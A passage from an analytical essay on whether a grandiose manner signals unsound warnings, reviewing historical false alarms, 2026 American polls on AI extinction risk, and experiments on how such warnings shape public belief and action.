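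The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat advises newspaper readers that "the more dramatic the result the less likely it is to be true," and a columnist in Jewish World Review endorses this advice. A reader can accept both Kabat and Mazur, though they seem to conflict, because Kabat is talking about how surprising a result is and Mazur about how hard people pushed it. The reader can start with a low probability for a dramatic claim and then ignore the publicity.

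#### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a larger review, which some people cite as evidence that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a minor or imaginary danger. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, failing those, national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions. The full list of 88 divides as follows:

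| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in the United States in 1976 |

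The review's figure of 4 in 88 is the share of over-regulation accusations that held up under a strict test, not the share of warnings that proved false. The test also excludes false warnings that regulators sensibly ignored. Most people would call the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism a false alarm, since large studies found no link, but it isn't among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. What regulators did about a warning doesn't matter to a listener who wants to know whether to believe it.

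The verdicts are also open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox responded to an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He welcomed the idea but argued that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. The Scientific Alliance, in a Cambridge Network article, called the agency's report highly political and the confidence threshold subjective. It also said that the review had left the MMR question open, which is wrong, as the table shows.

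Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. The share of false alarms depends most on how the 32 disputed cases are sorted. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If every disputed case also proved false, the share would be 36 of 64, more than half. Hansen and Tickner suspect that industries have manufactured some of the doubt about the disputed cases, which would make 36 of 64 an overestimate, but that has to be shown case by case.

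The review has no ratings of how the warnings sounded, so it can't supply the likelihood ratio. But it does describe a false alarm about swine flu that officials raised in a deliberately sober manner. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Officials took particular care to keep the press from presenting the outbreak as a "gloom and doom" scenario. Most members of the government's advisory committee favoured vaccinating everyone, and President Gerald Ford agreed. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, some people died from the vaccine, and the epidemic never came.

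Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, because three widely held theories about flu cycles all pointed to an epidemic. A listener who judged these officials by their manner would have trusted them and been wrong, for reasons unrelated to how they spoke.

### Four famous warnings

The same difficulty appears in warnings that people still cite in arguments about AI. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine, they said, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The idea that deodorant could damage the planet's atmosphere sounded far-fetched, and manufacturers attacked it as speculation. But Rowland and Molina had set out the chemistry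 in a scientific journal, where other chemists could check each reaction.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Slides by CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that the cuts prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The two chemists were right about the danger, though they hadn't foreseen that the worst damage would appear over Antarctica. A 1994 book that Hansen and Tickner cite still listed the ozone scare as needless.

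Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, sounded at least as grand and was wrong. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring the fight to feed humanity lost, and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade were terrible but killed far fewer people than he had predicted, and new crop varieties raised harvests in much of Asia. Ehrlich can't defend this forecast by saying that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said that no emergency programme could prevent it.

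The astronomer Carl Sagan made a more careful forecast and was also wrong. In January 1991, he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to spread widely, block sunlight and damage harvests across southern Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region, but little of it rose high enough to spread around the world, and Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print.

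Sagan had given a mechanism, as Rowland and Molina had, and most of it was sound, but he was wrong about how high the smoke would rise. He had earlier helped to raise the alarm about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would chill the Earth after a nuclear war. That warning held up better. According to *Merchants of Doubt*, as quoted by LitCharts, other researchers adjusted the size of the effect but broadly agreed that a nuclear war would significantly disturb the climate. He used similar physics to warn of two similar dangers, so a listener could hardly have told from his manner which warning would hold up.

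Headlines made OpenAI's February 2019 warning about GPT-2 sound grander than it did in the company's announcement. GPT-2 was a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

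Critics of AI warnings still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model did little visible harm, but it is less clear that the warning was unsound. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and people have since used stronger models for each of the purposes it named. GPT-2 is known as a false alarm in large part because journalists made OpenAI's claim sound more definite than it was. Readers who judge speakers by their manner should first check what the speakers said.

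Of the four warnings, Ehrlich's was the most certain and the most clearly wrong, which fits the research on forecasters. But a few different examples would be enough to suggest the opposite. Boisjoly's grand prediction of "a catastrophe of the highest order" was correct, and the swine flu campaign was wrong despite its sober tone.

### Why the historical record misleads

Famous warnings aren't a fair sample, because people remember them partly for their manner. Quiet warnings leave little trace if they came to nothing, and may survive only in the files of an inquiry if they proved right. A list of memorable warnings, both sound and unsound, will therefore contain mostly grandiose ones, so it can't show how common a grand manner is in either group. ACSH states in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, one of the main sources for the European review, that it chose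 scares that had each received widespread public attention. Bryce (2025) warns in *Media amplification under the floodlight* that research on single chosen topics can exaggerate their importance in the same way.

Mazur's cases have the same problem because they come from Lawless's collection of public controversies. A reviewer for the library magazine *Choice*, quoted by the bookseller Booktopia, pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true".

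A successful warning can also look false. Programmers warned that computers that stored only two digits of the year would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. They spent years repairing the software, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that there had never been a danger. They may be partly right, since countries that had prepared less also escaped serious trouble, but the lack of failures alone could not show whether the danger had been real.

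A grand manner could look like a sign of error even if it isn't one, because if loud warnings get results more often, fewer of the disasters they predict will happen. Bayesian Investor (2018) reviewed *Warnings*, a book about experts whose predictions of disaster went unheeded. The book includes one expert who was believed, and whose warning led to the protection of a nuclear site. The only difference from the others that the reviewer could find was that this expert seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

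Suppose there are 100 sound warnings and 400 unsound ones, and half of each group sound grandiose, so manner is unrelated to soundness. People heed 30 of the 50 grandiose sound warnings and 10 of the 50 plain sound ones, and prevent those disasters. A historian who calls a warning sound only if the disaster happened will count 60 sound warnings, of which 20, or 33 per cent, were grandiose. Of the 440 warnings the historian calls false, 230, or 52 per cent, were grandiose. The historian will conclude that a grand manner is a sign of error, but the difference arises only because people heeded more of the grandiose sound warnings and prevented those disasters.

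Probabilities cause a similar confusion. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing for people who manage disasters, says that a properly constructed warning isn't falsified if the risk doesn't materialise. By that standard, the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't falsify Hubinger's ten per cent, but it wouldn't falsify any other figure below 100 per cent either. Speakers deserve no credit for never having been refuted if no outcome could count against their warnings. Only a long series of warnings can show whether events that someone gives a ten per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

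We can never have a record of how correct warners of extinction sounded, because nobody would be left to write it. Every extinction warning on record has therefore either failed or not yet come due, and this would be true even if all the sound warnings had been modest and all the unsound ones grandiose. Failed prophecies of doom show only how mistaken warners talk. Any estimate of how much more often mistaken warners sound grandiose than correct ones has to come from smaller disasters, on the assumption that people who are right about those sound much like people who would be right about extinction.

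### A study that would measure the rates

Weather services can measure false alarms because they record every warning and then check whether a storm followed. About 75 per cent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect*, a study of how people in the Southeast respond to these warnings. Nobody keeps a similar record for technology, so researchers would have to compile one from past warnings.

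Mazur's approach is a good start. The Grantome summary of his research grant describes a plan to take more than 40 existing case studies, decide with hindsight which warnings were valid, and then look for features that had set the valid ones apart from the start. A better version would draw its cases at random from sources that also preserve quiet warnings, such as scientific journals, testimony to parliaments and engineers' internal memos. Researchers would fix the sources and years in advance so that nobody could later add cases they favoured.

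One group of readers would score the manner of each warning from the speaker's own words, not from headlines, and without knowing how the warning had turned out. They would score the size of the claim, its certainty, the speaker's self-importance and the vagueness of the mechanism separately, since some of these may suggest error and others accuracy. A second group, of specialists, would judge whether the danger had been real, taking into account what would probably have happened if nobody had acted. A third group would rate the argument using only the evidence available at the time. Comparing warnings whose arguments were rated equally good would then show whether manner still helps predict which dangers were real once a listener has checked the reasoning.

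The study would have to be much larger than Mazur's. Suppose a fifth of warnings are sound. If 50 per cent of the sound warnings and 70 per cent of the unsound ones were grandiose, researchers would need about 300 cases to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 20 and 60 per cent, about 55 cases would be enough. Specialists would disagree about whether many of the warnings were sound, as Cox did with Hansen and his colleagues, so the researchers should publish the results with the disputed cases counted first as sound and then as unsound. They would also have to leave out the most famous warnings, because anyone who scored Ehrlich's manner would already know how his prediction of famine turned out.

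## How the public has received the warnings

Experts who sound grandiose could lose their audience even if their manner is no sign that they are wrong. Polls from the weeks after Coxon's resignation suggest that most Americans took the danger seriously but distrusted the leaders of the companies creating it. The polls are less useful for showing whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, and they can't separate people's reactions to the claim from their reactions to how the experts made it.

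### Polls after Coxon's resignation

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Respondents chose a description of the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent chose "almost certain", 20 per cent chose a significant risk and 26 per cent chose a moderate risk, a total of 63 per cent. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development, and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

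Public First also asked Americans why AI leaders warn of extinction. About half thought the leaders believe what they say. Only 26 per cent thought they were trying to make their products seem powerful or important, though that explanation is popular among commentators.

Seventy per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) also reports that 17 per cent of each group thought this was almost certain. Public First put the same questions to adults in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and more than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

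Reuters and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Serious harm can be much less severe than extinction, so this figure doesn't measure belief in Coxon's claim. Fifty-five per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

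YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents tended to prefer slowing its development, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and a government would struggle to do both.

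Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Because the question said only that AI "could potentially" do this, people who thought it very unlikely could still answer that they were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

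### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Most Americans said they feared AI before Coxon resigned. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. Fifty-three per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and 63 per cent thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

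The ten-point rise from the 53 per cent to Public First's 63 per cent is not good evidence that the warnings worked, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance is a little over ten per cent could call that a moderate risk and also say that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. Public First would count this person among the worried and YouGov would not, even if their opinion had never changed.

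Other polls show how much the answers depend on the question and on who answers it. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 1,110 adults a similar question in late 2024, and MarketingProfs reports the results. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, three months before the resignation. In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked about several risks of AI.

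| Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
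| Late September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | A "high risk" of human extinction because of AI | 33% |

The last two figures differ by 40 points, though they are only weeks apart. Concern is unlikely to have fallen that far in October. Many people were probably concerned about extinction without thinking the risk high. Campaigners and sceptics could each cite a real poll to support their case, using the 73 per cent and the 33 per cent respectively.

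The first two rows are the easiest to compare. Concern fell by ten points between early 2023 and late 2024, and YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. So concern had both fallen and risen long before Coxon's thread, and a rise in September 2026 might have happened without him.

Two pollsters repeated a question after the resignation, although neither question was about extinction. Fifty-three per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac had already described views of AI as souring in the headline of its March release. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. Polls of that size each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about 4, and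 chance alone could explain the rise.

Even a large jump would have been hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development in the same weeks and people were still learning about the attack on Hugging Face. To isolate the effect, pollsters would have needed to ask people about extinction just before and just after they heard the warnings, and to ask similar people who hadn't heard them. Few such people were left by the Reuters/Ipsos poll, when 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. Those who had missed it probably already cared less about AI.

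### What Americans think of AI scientists

Polls about company leaders don't show what people think of the scientists who issue many of the warnings. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used national samples of between 1,538 and 1,716 adults, who rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 statements. The statements cover five factors:

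- credibility, meaning that the scientists are competent, trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence, which concerns unintended consequences, cutting corners and an attitude of superiority
- unbiasedness, meaning that they keep their biases out of their work
- self-correction, meaning that they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud
- benefit, both to the country and to the respondent

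AI scientists had the lowest overall rating of the three groups in both 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average ratings for the first two factors, and higher numbers are more favourable on both. The ratings of climate scientists are from 2023, and the others are from 2025.

| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
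| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Shared values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| No attitude of superiority | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| No unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| No cutting of corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |

Public ratings of AI and climate scientists differed most on unintended consequences, by 0.66 points. The gaps on trustworthiness and shared values were nearly as wide, but the gap on competence was only 0.18. People thought AI scientists knew their subject nearly as well as climate scientists did, but trusted them much less with the results. Similarly, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 per cent of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

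The rating for superiority comes closest to measuring whether AI scientists seem grandiose. On this item AI scientists scored almost the same as scientists in general (2.70 and 2.75), though climate scientists did better than both. In early 2025, Americans didn't seem to find AI scientists much more self-important than other scientists. Their main complaint was about what the work might cause. Coxon's thread and the coverage of it may have changed this since. Most respondents would also have had to judge "AI scientists" as a group without having heard any of them speak.

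A low score for prudence also doesn't necessarily mean that people would discount a warning. Someone who believes that AI scientists are releasing something whose effects they can't foresee already accepts part of what Coxon said. The scientists' own warnings may even have lowered the score. Walter and colleagues note that news coverage of AI had become more negative, but they leave the question of whether it changed opinion to later studies.

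Ratings of AI scientists differed little by political leaning. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. This may not last. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and in the October 2026 poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

### Believing a warning from people one distrusts

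In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of Americans surveyed were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent, and probably more, don't trust these leaders but share a fear that several of them have voiced.

People can distrust someone's motives or judgement without doubting what he knows. If the head of a tobacco company said that cigarettes were more dangerous than the public realised, many people would believe him but still not want him to write the health regulations. The ratings of competence and trustworthiness reported by Walter and colleagues suggest that Americans see AI scientists similarly.

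With AI, believing a warning can even lead people to distrust the person who gives it. An executive who says his product might kill everyone, but keeps building it, sounds reckless to anyone who believes him. Listeners who think he is exaggerating to increase sales have a different reason to distrust him. Both groups would tell Quinnipiac that they had no trust in AI leaders, though they disagree about the danger. Coxon's own message was that nobody should trust the two companies to act responsibly, so some of the 74 per cent may have been agreeing with him.

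People can also believe the claim for reasons unrelated to the speaker. They may have read about the Hugging Face attack, or have believed for years that machines would get out of control, a view that a majority held in October 2025. They then hardly need to trust the speaker, because the warning confirms what they already think.

Listeners can also believe that a speaker is sincere and still reject the forecast. Half of Public First's respondents thought the leaders who warn of extinction were sincere, but some of them may have thought those leaders were mistaken. Trust in a speaker's honesty is therefore a poor guide to whether listeners accept the forecast. Quinnipiac's figure is a worse guide because it concerns executives and doesn't cover Hinton or employees who resigned.

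### How people respond to the case for extinction

Experiments can measure the effect of a warning better than polls can, because researchers control what people see. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early study by Alexia Georgiadis, which tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults in 2023. The items included a video of Elon Musk billed as his "last warning", a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears, and a short article in Vox. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

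Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and more than 90 per cent did not mention AI at first. After they saw a video or article, an average of 40 per cent mentioned it for the first time or ranked it higher. The videos had a larger effect than the articles, but they also had different speakers and content, so the result does not show that a dramatic manner persuades people.

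The study had no control group. Participants estimated the chance of extinction, watched a warning, then gave a second estimate, so they could easily guess which way the researcher expected their answer to go. Some would also have changed their answers without seeing anything, since few people have a fixed estimate. A group that watched a video on another subject would have shown how much of the increase came from this. The Observatory campaigns for more awareness of existential risk. The study also didn't check how long the effect lasted.

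*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the event.

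Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies continued developing AI largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
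| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row gives critics only weak evidence that knowledge protects people from a grand argument. Two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs. If people who change their estimates are equally likely to raise or lower them, there is a one in four chance that two such people would both lower them. Experts had probably also heard the case before, so they had less reason to change their estimates whether the case was good or bad. Greater knowledge also doesn't always go with less concern. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent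 of everyone.

The newcomers' results are more solid, but they come from people who had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before the talk, the typical respondent put the risk at about 50 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher had answered 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The surveys were anonymous, which would have reduced any wish to please him but not removed it.

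Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their minds. But an hour of argument can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and nobody can yet check which of their two estimates was better.

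### Extinction stories and present harms

Those two studies measured whether people become more afraid of extinction, but the critics who call the warnings a smokescreen worry that they distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

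Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter. In the last experiment, participants gave all three ratings.

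Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

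One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If a few headlines about extinction made people care much less about present harms, the third experiment should have shown it.

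But the experiments are weaker evidence about politics than about private opinion. A survey respondent can give both extinction and biased software a rating of ten, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to address. The *Nature* editors and the AI Now Institute mostly fear that officials will make the wrong choice. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than weeks of coverage like that of September 2026.

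Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the manner as constant as they could. To test the effect of a grand manner, researchers would have to present the same AI warning from the same expert and vary only the manner. Neither Georgiadis nor Kestin and Soares did this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also call for controlled studies that compare different ways of framing AI risk.

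For example, researchers could write two versions of Hubinger's reply to Coxon. Both would give his name, his job, a more than ten per cent chance of catastrophe over a decade, and the same account of how it would happen. One would state this flatly, while the other would add emotional language and suggest that the fate of humanity rests on a handful of people like him. Researchers would randomly assign each reader one version and check that readers found the second more grandiose.

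Some kinds of grandiosity are harder to test. If the grandiose version of a warning says that AI "will" kill everyone, it makes a different claim from the original, and if it leaves out the mechanism, it gives readers less information. Readers could reasonably react to those differences in content rather than to the tone. Emotional language and self-importance are easier to vary without changing the claim.

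The experiment wouldn't have to be unusually large. If 50 per cent of readers trusted the plain speaker and 45 per cent the grandiose one, researchers would need about 1,560 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total, roughly 3,100, is about the same as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. Experiments on tone in other sciences are only a partial substitute, because few other scientists warn the public that their own field might kill everyone.

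### From belief to action

Such an experiment should measure belief, trust and willingness to act separately, because a warning can raise one without raising the others. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI among those issues. These voters already expected something worse than Hubinger did, so he and Coxon would have had little left to persuade them of.

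The respondents may have had sensible reasons. A voter could expect extinction in several centuries, or think that no politician can prevent it. Others may have picked "likely" without much thought, because answering a pollster has no consequences for them. Americans also use the technology they say they fear. SmarterArticles points out that in the October 2025 survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

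Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

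Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and respond poorly to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They say they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

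This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that warnings of extinction fail to move people. Even if all 18 messages had made every participant want to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. The method also measures what people say would move them, and no one in the study had to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's score a lot. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the score for mental health. A better-written warning of extinction might similarly have raised its theme's score.

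The ranking does fit other evidence about what worries Americans most. In a Chapman University survey from the spring of 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). In the ABC poll that October, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Present and near-term dangers worried more people than extinction, even after a month in which extinction dominated the news about AI.

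Campaigners can also win support for safety rules from people who don't share their fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 per cent of respondents supported the standards without expressing that concern. Some of them were probably thinking of hacking or jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to build on such support, because audits and tests that lawmakers introduce to protect children could later help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

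In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. Coxon's thread then drew a huge audience, and members of Congress began to take an interest. It may have succeeded where earlier warnings failed because it told the story of a person who had left his job, or because it came two months after the Hugging Face attack. Its blunt language may also have helped, but Coxon published only one version of the thread, so there is no milder version to compare it with.

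## Whether experts should speak bluntly or with restraint

People who shared Coxon's fear had argued about how to express it long before he posted. Some wanted experts to say outright that AI could kill everyone. Others wanted them to talk about nearer and more familiar harms, or to admit how unsure they were and explain how the harm would happen.

Soares argues for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so an expert who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches the audience to find the fear shameful. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might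 wipe people "completely off the map", and that this could start within three years.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares had wanted the bill to name extinction as the danger. Senator Ted Cruz had objected that regulation would help China, and J.D. Vance that it would help the big technology companies. Soares concluded that politicians hadn't understood what the bill's supporters feared. He adds that people who expect everyone to die sound "fishy" when they ask for annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both views.

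His newer evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom he approached declined to comment. Also, nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison.

The case for warning about nearer harms starts with how fear affects an audience. Emily Forlini, writing in Fortune, complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". *defeatism as disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of a pitfall in fear-based appeals and points to dangers that already exist, such as AI helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In September 2026, according to Gulf News, Amodei warned of a nearer danger, saying that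 within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause billions of dollars of damage. Some experts called the idea far-fetched, but security specialists can at least test how much of it current models can do.

This advice suits experts who worry most about the nearer harm. An expert who thinks extinction matters most, but talks about jobs because that message tests better, is choosing a subject for its effect. Listeners who find out may trust that expert less.

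Coxon has conceded that he falls short of the third kind of advice. He wrote on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Part of the difficulty is logical. "An AI-designed virus kills everyone" can't be more probable than "AI kills everyone", because the first is only one way for the second to happen. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a general claim, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. An expert who gives one scenario may therefore persuade listeners for a bad reason, or let critics refute that scenario and think they have refuted the rest. It would be more honest to describe one scenario in detail and say how much of the total risk it accounts for.

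An expert can follow most of this advice at the same time. Soares explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" in the same interview where he talked about human extinction. Hubinger, replying to Coxon, stated the fear, gave a number and presented it as a personal view, but said little about how people would die.

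### Humility and arrogance

Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) tested something close to grandiosity in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*. In one experiment, 317 Americans read about Susan Moore, an invented researcher who studied treatments for long Covid. A colleague described her as "not afraid to assert what she knows" in the arrogant version and "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" in the humble one, while a neutral version left out her manner. Readers rated her trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 6.43 for the humble version, 6.17 for the neutral one and 5.62 for the arrogant one. Seeming arrogant clearly lowered trust, but the gain from seeming humble was small enough to be chance.

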